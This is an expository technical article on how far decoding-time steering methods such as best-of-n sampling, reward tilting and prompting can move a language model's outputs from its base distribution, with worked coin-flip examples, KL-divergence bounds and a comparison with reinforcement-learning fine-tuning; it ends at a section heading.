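# How far decoding-time steering can move a language model from its first draft

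## What it means for an output to be within reach

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling routine draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. Decoding-time steering is any method that changes the output of this loop without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. The base model is the model before steering, and it may already have been trained to follow instructions. A first draft is a complete response sampled from the base model before any revision.

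The methods intervene at different points. Best-of-n sampling draws n first drafts and returns the one a separate scorer rates highest. Guided decoding reweights the next-token probabilities at every step using a second signal, such as a value function, which estimates how well the base model would finish the text so far. Revision edits or rewrites a finished first draft. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states, the arrays of numbers that pass from layer to layer, while the model generates. The usual alternative is to change the model's weights, either by fine-tuning on sample responses or by using reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that score well.

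Whether steering without retraining can produce behaviour that the base model would almost never show depends a good deal on what "can" means.

### Why "impossible" is rarely the right word

The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor comes from a function called softmax. The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and neither does any finite string of tokens. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from this fact but adds that, in practice,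 many correct answers have probabilities so low that no realistic number of samples would turn them up.

Truncated sampling, which many systems use, is the exception because it discards unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a general formula in which the sampler sets the probabilities of the discarded tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum. A string that needs a discarded token is therefore impossible at that setting, but an operator can make it possible again by loosening the cut-off. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat the truncation rule and the sampling temperature (which flattens or sharpens the probabilities) as part of the system under test.

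Fine-tuning does not change the list of possible strings either. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that standard fine-tuning never drives a softmax probability to exactly zero, so the model can still produce any string it could produce before training. They raise this as a problem for guaranteeing that a model will avoid certain outputs. It also means that we cannot distinguish fine-tuning from decoding-time steering just by looking at which strings are possible.

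Very unlikely outputs still matter when a model answers enough queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to the same query and measured how often a given behaviour appeared. Many queries had a small but non-zero rate, including some that the model refused nearly every time. If a behaviour appears once in a million responses, a test of a thousand responses has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, while a service that produces a billion responses will produce about a thousand cases.

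### Possible, likely and affordable

"Within reach" can mean three different things. It can mean that a given string is possible at all, that a kind of behaviour can be made likely, or that somebody can make it likely with feasible effort and the guidance they actually have.

Suppose a toy model generates 20 tokens, each heads or tails with probability one half, and the target is a run of 20 heads. That run has probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, as does every other sequence, including whichever one the model has just generated. The target is rare as a behaviour because only one sequence counts as a success. If the target were "at least 15 heads", 21,700 sequences would count, and the base model would produce one of them about 2.1 per cent of the time. Any particular page of ordinary prose is also extremely improbable, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all acceptable responses.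 Wu and colleagues define access in this way, calling a question accessible at a threshold ε if the model's correct responses have a total probability above ε.

How much work it takes to reach an output depends on what the person steering knows. Someone who knows that the target is all heads can block the tails token at each of the 20 steps and get the sequence on the first attempt. Someone who has only a checker, which returns yes or no for a finished sequence, must sample about a million sequences on average to get a yes. The base model and the output are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the guidance.

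Exact guidance can be too hard to compute even when outputs are easy to check. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find), there is an efficient model and an efficient checker for which no efficient next-token model exactly reproduces the base model's distribution over the outputs that pass. In their construction, the base model writes a hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the checker verifies the solution. The distribution over correct outputs is well defined, but a program that generated it token by token would have to determine whether a solution existed while still writing the problem. This is a worst case, and the theorem leaves room for good approximations, but it rules out any efficient general method for turning a checker into an exact guide.

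### Distance from the base model

To compare methods one needs a measure of how far each has moved the model. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the base model's distribution over responses and Q is the steered one, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = average, over responses y drawn from Q, of log [Q(y) / P(y)].

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite if Q can produce anything that P gives probability zero.

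This gives a price for certainty. Let A be a set of responses with total probability p under the base model, and let Q be any steered distribution that always lands in A. Inside A, the base probability P(y) equals p times P(y | A), the probability of y once one knows that the response is in A. Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | A)) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the total is at least −log p. It equals −log p when Q is the base model conditioned on A, which is the distribution produced by sampling until a response falls in A and returning that response. Kim and colleagues use this conditioned model as their ideal target because, of all distributions that always satisfy a constraint, it is the closest to the base model.

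For the run of 20 heads, the divergence is −log(2⁻²⁰) = 20 × 0.693, or 13.9 nats. Each token contributes log 2, because its probability rises from one half to one. Making "at least 15 heads" certain requires only 3.9 nats. If the steered model produces the full run only half of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about 6.2 nats.

These figures measure how far the output distribution moves, not the effort required to move it. The distance is 13.9 nats whether a person blocks tails or waits for the checker to return a yes.

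### Rewards and the tilted distribution

Most goals are matters of degree, so a yes-or-no event describes them poorly. The usual alternative is a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y) standing in for what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gold reward, which would reflect users' preferences perfectly, from the proxy rewards that developers train on noisy human judgements and use in practice.

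Given a reward, a common objective is to maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that gradually lowering λ gives the highest average reward achievable at each KL budget, and that no method can exceed this limit, including those that never optimise this objective directly.

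*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the tilted distribution to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s and describes its two extremes. With no weight on the reward, the tilted distribution is the same as the base model's. With unlimited weight, it contains only the best-scoring responses among those to which the base model gives some probability. At any weight, tilting cannot produce a response to which the base model gives zero probability.

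In the coin-flip example, let the reward be 1 for 20 heads and 0 for everything else. At 1/λ = 5, the tilted model produces the run only about once in 7,000 attempts. At 1/λ = 13.9, which is also the KL divergence in nats needed to make the run certain, it produces the run half the time, and at 1/λ = 20 it does so 99.8 per cent of the time. In theory, then, a strong enough tilt makes any possible response likely, but a decoding method still has to draw samples from the tilted distribution.

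### Coverage

How hard it is to reach the responses one wants depends largely on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by dividing one by the total probability of the best-scoring responses to each prompt, then averaging over prompts. For a single prompt, this is the expected number of generations needed to get one of those responses. Larger values mean lower coverage, and the coin-flip model scores 1,048,576.

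The coverage figure is an average of waiting times, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, and the model answers 99 of them correctly half the time and the other one correctly once in a million tries. The average waiting time is about 10,000 generations, although a typical prompt needs two. A single coverage figure for a whole test set is therefore a poor guide to any particular prompt.

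Huang and colleagues use the measure for both selection and training, since reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also learns nothing from a batch where every response is wrong. KL divergence is not a substitute for it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) compares KL divergence with a coverage profile, which records how well a model keeps enough probability on rare but good responses. On a graph reasoning task, the coverage profile was the better predictor of how often at least one of N sampled answers would be correct.

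### Reachable sets under prompting

In control theory, the study of how inputs drive a system towards a desired state, the reachable set from a given starting state is all the outputs that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce within a given time. A system is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach every output in that range from every starting state. For a chat model, the starting state is the opening text, the inputs are whatever the user adds, and the output is some measured property of the reply.

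In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied the definition to single tokens. For short passages from Wikipedia, they searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. Across Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85 per cent for the 75 tokens that the model already ranked highest. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46 per cent, though some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prefix of four tokens or fewer.

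These are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prefix that exists. Steering one token is also much easier than steering a paragraph. Still, the result limits what one can infer from a small base probability, because a new prompt replaces the distribution from which the first draft comes, and an output that is very rare under one prompt may be common under another. Soatto and colleagues had earlier proved a stronger result, that language models are controllable "in the space of meanings", but *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that the proof holds only under idealised assumptions.

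In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured reach for one behaviour, the formality of a story. They asked three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a given degree of formality, and a separate neural network scored each story from 0 to 1. When the score missed the request, an automatic reply told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each dialogue ran for five turns and began with an opening unrelated to formality.

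Nobody can try every input, so the researchers sample them. They divide the range of scores into N bins and aim to find every bin that holds at least 5 per cent of the outcomes. One dialogue misses such a bin with probability at most 0.95, and m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most 0.95ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N × 0.95ᵐ. With ten bins, 104 dialogues bring this below 5 per cent. The researchers repeat the procedure from many openings and report the controllable set, here the scores reachable from at least 90 per cent of openings.

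When the prompt contained no worked examples, none of the three models was controllable over the full range within five turns. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) singles out Gemma3-4B, reporting that most of its output range remained out of reach after five turns of feedback, although the chart's caption describes the controllable set as "barely half" of the range. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that no permitted sequence of inputs could push the model into the remainder. The measurement supports a weaker claim, because a score falls outside the set if it appears in too few dialogues or from too few openings, and Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that the requested scores were attainable with some input.

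Just adding five worked examples to the first message reversed the result for Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which both became controllable over the whole range by the fifth turn, but not for SmolLM3-3B. Success on one property also did not carry over to another. When the target was the average word length in a sentence, Qwen3-4B, again with five examples, covered only 7 per cent of the range. A reachable set therefore describes a model together with a particular way of steering it, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold if the inputs, the openings or the scorer change.

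A model that can reach every score may still miss the one requested. In a comparison of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given one turn and no examples, the controllable share of the formality range grew with model size. But the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for answers scattered at random.

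## Best-of-n: choosing among samples

Best-of-n sampling chooses among first drafts without changing the distribution they come from, which makes it the easiest decoding method to analyse exactly. A new prompt, by contrast, changes that distribution.

### The algorithm and its cap

Given a prompt, the operator draws n complete responses independently from the base model, scores each one with a reward model and returns the response with the highest score. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can instead check whether an answer is correct. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward and computation, in which a larger n raises the expected reward but each additional draw adds less than the one before.

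Whatever the scorer, best-of-n cannot make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. To return a response y, the method must first draw it. Each draw is y with probability P(y), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances. Writing Q for the distribution of returned responses,

Q(y) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(y))ⁿ ≤ n · P(y).

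The same holds for any set of acceptable responses, with their total probability p in place of P(y). The argument doesn't depend on the scores, so the cap is the same for a perfect reward model as for a poor one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for the case where no two responses have the same reward. Sort the responses from lowest reward to highest and lay them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its base probability. Drawing a response then amounts to picking a random point on the line and seeing which response it lands in. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. All n points fall to the left of a position t with probability tⁿ, so if y occupies the stretch from b to a,

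Q(y) = aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹).

The first bracket is P(y), and the second has n terms, none greater than one, which gives the cap again.

The exact formula also implies that a rare response at reward quantile t becomes about n·tⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. At n = 64, this factor is close to 64 for the very best responses and 34 at the 99th percentile of reward. It falls to one at about the 94th percentile, and responses below that become less likely than before. A response of median quality is almost never selected.

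### How far the distribution moves

The same picture gives the KL divergence. If every individual response is very rare, the line is effectively continuous, and the divergence is the average of log(n·tⁿ⁻¹) over the positions that best-of-n returns. This is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log t. Since that average is −1/n,

KL(Q ‖ P) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 8.2 nats at n = 10,000. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats.

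Papers on alignment from 2020 onwards used this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and they illustrate the gap with a model that has two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1. The reward equals the output, so best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the steered model outputs 1 almost every time, and its divergence from the base model rises toward a limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing, and at n = 64 it is already more than four times the true divergence.

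The formula overshoots because it counts all movement along the line, but a reader sees only the response in which the chosen point lies. Moving the point to the right within one response's stretch does not change the text. When a single response fills half the line, most of the movement leaves the text unchanged. The data processing inequality is the general rule in information theory that discarding detail, here the point's position within a stretch, cannot increase a divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) used a strong form of this inequality to extend the bound to models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

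The bound gets looser as the draws repeat one another more often. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate when n²δ is far below one, in which case n draws will rarely contain the same response twice. But if the best response has probability ε and nε is much greater than one, the gap grows roughly as log(nε). The formula thus tends to be accurate for long, open-ended replies and loose for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

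The true divergence can also rise in steps. In another of the paper's examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has probability one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon levels off because best-of-n returns the second-best output almost every time. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear among the samples. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would see a flat curve and might conclude that more samples would not find a better output.

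### How many draws a rare response needs

Suppose the scorer for the coin-flip model gives 1 to a run of 20 heads and 0 to everything else. With 64 draws, best-of-n returns the run with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)⁶⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. The n-fold cap, 64 × 2⁻²⁰, rounds to the same figure. With 10,000 draws, the chance is still just under 1 per cent.

The chance that all n draws fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95 per cent chance of success requires an n large enough to bring this down to 0.05. For small p this takes about 3/p draws, which here is 3.1 million, or 63 million generated tokens. Each additional head in the target doubles the number of draws needed, so a run of 30 heads would take about 3.2 billion.

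A more informative reward does not help with this target. If the reward counts heads, best-of-64 returns a sequence with at least 15 heads 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for a single draw. But it finds the full run just as rarely as before, because every draw starts from scratch and a draft with 18 heads does not improve the next one.

An operator can also leave n open and sample until a response scores above some threshold, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The n-fold cap doesn't apply, because the number of draws has no limit. The average number of draws is 1/p, which is 1,048,576 for the run of heads. Beirami and colleagues also show how to measure the KL divergence from the base model without knowing p. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), averaged over many runs, equals that divergence.

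On real tasks the success probability p varies from prompt to prompt. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one sample rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, n, across several domains with automatic checking. For a single problem, the chance of success climbs from 5 to 95 per cent while n grows about sixtyfold, and is nearly flat on either side. A test set whose problems differ in p by many orders of magnitude would be expected to show a steady rise over a much wider range of n, because each increase in n brings a few more problems within reach.

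These figures count a problem as solved if any sample is correct, but best-of-n still has to pick that sample out. When the reward model is imperfect, drawing more samples also gives bad responses more chances to get a high score. The bound on best-of-n's losses in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) includes a reward-error term that grows with n, and according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, simply raising n can make results worse.

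In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how the n that best-of-n needs varies with the base model's probabilities. For each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, they found the smallest n at which the samples included a response that a separate classifier judged safe. They then grouped the requests by this n and compared the log-probabilities that the base model gave to safe responses. The lower the log-probability, the larger the required n. They use this result to motivate Simple Energy Adaptation, their proposed method, which revises a draft.

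Yuan and colleagues describe the growth in n as exponential. It is exponential in the log-probability, which means that n is proportional to one over the probability, as the coin-flip calculation predicts. The measurement is a rough check on that rule because the number of draws needed for a first success varies between runs by about as much as its average, and because the log-probability of one safe response is only a proxy for the total probability of all safe responses.

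The paper's main results cover sample sizes that people use in practice. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model, the share of harmful responses fell from 66.0 per cent to 49.2 per cent at n = 8 and 43.7 per cent at n = 32, then was 43.9 per cent at n = 64. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, it fell from 14.4 per cent to 8.7 per cent at n = 32 and was 8.9 per cent at n = 64. The average reward kept rising for both models. These totals could mean either that the last 32 samples rarely supplied a safe answer where the first 32 had none, or that the reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones.

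### The coverage profile

The 1/p rule deals with one prompt and one set of acceptable responses. To treat a whole task at once, *The Coverage Principle* compares the base model P with a second distribution T, which produces good responses to the task's prompts. The coverage profile at level N is

Cov_N(T ‖ P) is the probability that T(y | x) / P(y | x) ≥ N, where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from T.

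The profile at N is the share of T's responses that are at least N times rarer under the base model than under T. Small values are good. If T always writes 20 heads, that response is 1,048,576 times rarer under the base model, so the profile is one for every N up to that number and zero beyond it. If T chooses evenly among the 21,700 sequences with at least 15 heads, the profile drops from one to zero at about N = 48.

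For tasks with a right-or-wrong reward, the central result is that the gap between T's success rate and that of best-of-n is of the same order as Cov_N when the number of draws is proportional to N. In this sense, good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed.

Rejection sampling, a standard technique for drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another, shows why this is sufficient. Suppose that no response is more than N times rarer under P than under T. Rejection sampling draws a response y from P and keeps it with probability T(y)/(N·P(y)). The kept responses follow T exactly, and on average one draw in N is kept. A few times N draws will therefore almost always include a response as good as one from T. Best-of-n with a reliable checker does at least as well on the same draws, since it returns a correct response whenever there is one.

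The condition is necessary because of the n-fold cap. If a response is more than N times rarer under P than under T, N draws cannot make it as common as it is under T. But the condition is necessary only in the worst case, because the base model may give plenty of probability to other correct responses. Suppose T always writes 20 heads but the task accepts any sequence with at least 15. The profile at N = 100 is then as bad as it can be, yet 100 draws include an accepted sequence 88 per cent of the time.

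A model's pre-training loss can improve while its coverage gets worse. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log P(y | x) over the training data. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, this equals KL(D ‖ P), the divergence from the data distribution D to the model, which is the average of log[D(y | x)/P(y | x)]. The coverage profile is the probability that this log ratio exceeds log N, and that probability can rise even as the average falls.

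Suppose 99 per cent of the prompts in a training set are routine and 1 per cent are hard problems, all answered correctly. An early version of the model gives the routine responses a log ratio of 1 nat and the hard solutions a log ratio of 5, so it solves a hard problem correctly about once in 150 draws. Further training lowers the log ratio to 0.5 on the routine responses but raises it to 20 on the hard solutions. The average falls from 1.04 to 0.70 nats, so the training loss improves. But the probability that a thousand draws on a hard problem include a correct solution drops from nearly one to almost zero.

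The researchers saw a milder version of this on a graph reasoning task, where KL divergence fell throughout training but coverage sometimes got worse. They also tried choosing among saved versions of the model with a tournament that compares their estimated coverage. The versions it picked did better over many samples than the version with the lowest KL divergence. The tournament relies on estimates because computing the coverage profile directly requires knowing the data distribution.

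A low divergence does guarantee some coverage, since

Cov_N(D ‖ P) ≤ KL(D ‖ P) / log(N/e),

where e is 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. The guarantee is very weak, however. With a divergence of 5 nats, bringing the bound down to 10 per cent would take an N above 10²². Divergence over whole responses also tends to grow with their length, so on long outputs the bound soon stops being useful.

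Coverage can be good even when the divergence is large. Suppose a rare output occurs on average once in 1,000 examples, and a training set of 1,000 happens to omit it. A model that exactly matches this training set gives the rare output zero probability, so its divergence is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.001 because it covers everything else. In the graph experiments, KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. *The Coverage Principle* proves that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, and can do so faster than it improves cross-entropy.

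The proof assumes that some model in the class under training matches the data distribution. Applying the result to a particular task also requires the data to contain good responses to that task. If the data distribution answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the model's profile relative to the data is ε at level N/10, the shortfall on the task after about N draws is at most around 10ε. If the data hardly ever contain a correct answer, good coverage of the data is not useful evidence about performance on the task.

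### Changing what is sampled

Better selection among the same samples cannot make up for poor coverage. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier result for methods that take all their samples from one fixed prompt. Let M be the smallest number for which the best-responding distribution's probabilities exceed M times the base model's by at most ε in total. With fewer than M samples, any such method will fail to come within ε of the best result on some problem, however it selects. If the reward is accurate, plain best-of-n comes within 2ε using M·log(1/ε) samples, so better selection can add little, and further improvement has to come from changing the distribution that supplies the samples.

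*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) does this by putting good examples in the prompt. For each query, the method retrieves high-reward responses to related queries. The base model rewrites these in the format and style of the task, and the rewritten responses become the examples. The method then applies ordinary best-of-n, drawing N samples from the new prompt and using a reward model to choose among them.

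Lei and colleagues tested the method on safety and mathematical reasoning with several base models. It gave better results than selection alone at the same N, and reached the same performance with a smaller N. Its accuracy was 88.7 per cent on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 54.4 per cent on MATH500 (competition problems). These are final accuracies, and the gain is the difference from plain best-of-n with the same model. The method also needs a stock of high-reward responses to related queries, which ordinary best-of-n does not need.

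The number of draws needed could fall sharply because a small change in each token's probability compounds over a response. Suppose the coin-flip model could imitate examples, and a few head-heavy sequences in the prompt raised the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8. The run of 20 heads would then have probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about 260 draws instead of 3.1 million. Best-of-n could still raise the run's probability at most n-fold, but the starting probability would be 12,000 times higher.

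Examples in a prompt can shift a model's outputs only by a limited amount. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain earlier outputs with their scores. In experiments with several language models, the outputs moved towards the high-scoring examples. The models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the prompt affects the next token, correlated strongly with the scores. For a simplified model of the hidden states, Kaneko and Baldwin derived an upper bound on how far a limited change in attention can move the output distribution.

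The examples can also come from the model's own drafts. Yu and colleagues propose a sequential version of best-of-n that adds every draft scoring above a threshold to the prompt for the next draw. The other drafts are only candidates for the final answer. The method uses the same reward model as plain best-of-n. In their experiments across several models and benchmarks, it made better use of a fixed sampling budget than existing methods.

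Yu and colleagues treat the base model as a mixture of writers, in which each string of responses in the training data comes from a single writer. When good drafts fill the prompt, the model shifts its predictions towards the writers most likely to have produced them. Because the prompt can only change the weights on the writers, no prompt can make the best answer more likely than it is under the writer most likely to give it. They prove that this limit sets a minimum number of draws for every sequential method. That minimum is lower than the minimum for a fixed prompt whenever the writers differ.

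If the most favourable writer in a coin-flip mixture produces heads with probability 0.8, getting the run of 20 heads still takes 87 draws on average, even with perfectly chosen examples. The original coin-flip model is a single writer whose tokens don't depend on earlier ones, so filling its prompt with heads would not reduce the number of draws.

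## How much reward a given distance from the base model can buy

Choosing among samples and other steering methods raise the average reward and move the output distribution away from the base model, but they gain different amounts of reward at a given KL divergence. The reward–KL frontier is the highest average reward that any distribution over responses can have at each divergence. The tilted distribution lies on this curve, so a formula for its reward also gives the maximum average reward that any other method can reach at the same divergence.

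### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, proved that for any single prompt

average reward under Q − average reward under P = λ · [KL(Q ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ Q)],

where P is the base model and Q is the tilted distribution. KL(Q ‖ P) averages over responses from the steered model, and KL(P ‖ Q) averages over responses from the base model.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted distribution and rearranging gives

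r(y) = λ · log[Q(y)/P(y)] + λ · log Z.

The right-hand side averages to λ · KL(Q ‖ P) + λ · log Z over responses from Q, and to −λ · KL(P ‖ Q) + λ · log Z over responses from P. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the log Z terms and leaves the formula.

As it stands, the formula cannot forecast anything, because computing the divergences requires Q. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrote the gain as a covariance under the base model:

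gain = Cov(r, w), with w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z.

The weight w(y) is the factor by which tilting multiplies the probability of y. The covariance is the average of r · w minus the product of the averages of r and w. These averages are over the base model's responses, so anyone who can sample from the base model and score the samples can estimate the gain without training anything.

Suppose a model has only two responses, a bad one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. Let λ be 1/log 9, or about 0.455, so that exp(1/λ) is 9. Tilting multiplies the good response's weight by 9, from 0.1 to 0.9. The two weights are then equal, so each response has probability one half after renormalising. The average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. The divergence of the tilted model from the base model is 0.511 nats, the reverse divergence is 0.368 nats,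 and λ times their sum is 0.4. The covariance of r and w gives the same gain. Z is 1.8, so w is 5 for the good response and 0.556 for the bad one. The average of r · w is 0.5, and subtracting the product of the averages of r and w, 0.1 × 1, leaves 0.4.

An estimate from samples can only account for responses that were sampled. Ten draws from this model include no good response about 35 per cent of the time, and the estimated gain is then zero. The estimated divergence is also limited to log n nats, because the estimator reweights the n sampled responses, and the furthest it can move from equal weights is to put all the weight on one response. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the estimated frontier therefore cannot extend beyond 9.2 nats, short of the 13.9 nats needed to make the run of 20 heads certain. If only that run earned a reward, the samples would almost always miss it, and the estimated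 frontier would be flat at zero.

### Diminishing returns

In earlier experiments, the reward gain grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* explains this with an upper bound. If the rewards of base-model responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no method can gain more than √(2σ² · KL). In the two-response example, σ² can be set to one quarter, so the bound at 0.511 nats is 0.51, while the true maximum is 0.40.

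When the rewards are exactly normally distributed, the frontier coincides with the ceiling, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Best-of-n's divergence grows only roughly as log n, so large gains take many samples. A gain of two standard deviations takes 2 nats, or about 20 samples, and a gain of four takes 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. A base model whose rewards have heavier tails has a higher ceiling, because some of its rare responses score much better than the rest.

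### How close best-of-n comes

Let the reward in the coin-flip example be the number of heads. The tilted distribution is then a biased coin, because the reward adds up token by token. Best-of-64 averages 15.1 heads and has a divergence of 3.1 nats from the base model. A biased coin with the same divergence lands heads 77 per cent of the time and averages 15.4 heads. The base model averages 10, so best-of-64 obtains about 95 per cent of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

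*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as responses grow longer. The proof covers memoryless models, in which each token is independent of the ones before it, and rewards that are sums of per-token scores. It also requires the token probabilities to differ, at least slightly, which rules out a fair coin. Suppose n is exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens in the response and δ is the divergence allowed per token, in nats. As m grows, the divergence between the two methods' output distributions, divided by m, goes to zero.

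The number of draws in this limit soon becomes impractical. At 0.15 nats per token, a response of 20 tokens needs about 20 draws, and one of 200 tokens needs about ten trillion. The theorem also doesn't cover real language models, whose tokens depend heavily on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the methods numerically on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n was within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the difference was still below 0.5 nats.

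Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap on language models. For summarisation, they used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They estimated each frontier from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt and ran best-of-n with n from 1 to 10,000.

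The researchers compared best-of-n with three training methods. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample responses during training and make the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each algorithm on each task, they tried between 13 and 18 combinations of training settings. The table gives the largest reward gain within the range of the estimated frontier, which covers divergences up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summaries.

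| Method | Safety (Zephyr-7B) | Summaries (Pythia-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-n reached at least 98 per cent of the maximum on both tasks and stayed on or near the frontier at smaller divergences. The trained models reached between 55 and 77 per cent. The PPO figure for summaries is probably too high, since the researchers left the two highest-scoring runs out of their main chart for being too noisy, and the best remaining run gained 0.187. DPO is at a disadvantage in this test, which scores it with a reward model it never used in training.

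It is still unclear why the training methods fall short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the shortfall as a structural limitation, but they also cite work in which calibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. They suggest that training may draw too few samples per prompt.

Best-of-n's efficiency requires a lot of computation. Getting close to the frontier at the largest divergences took nearly 10,000 generations per prompt, each scored by the reward model. The researchers call this impractical for deployment. A trained model needs one generation per prompt once training is finished.

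The comparison also fixes the base model and the reward, and it measures reward gained per nat, not how far each method can move from the base model. Training can continue past 9.14 nats, whereas best-of-n with 10,000 draws cannot exceed about 8.2. The comparison also doesn't address whether reinforcement learning finds solutions that sampling would miss.

Methods with similar average rewards can also differ widely in how often they produce rare outputs. At a divergence of 3.1 nats, the biased coin produces 20 heads in a row about once in 180 attempts. Best-of-64 has almost the same average number of heads at that divergence, but it produces that run only about once in 16,000 attempts. This difference barely affects the frontier, because such a rare output contributes very little to the average.

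### When the scorer is wrong

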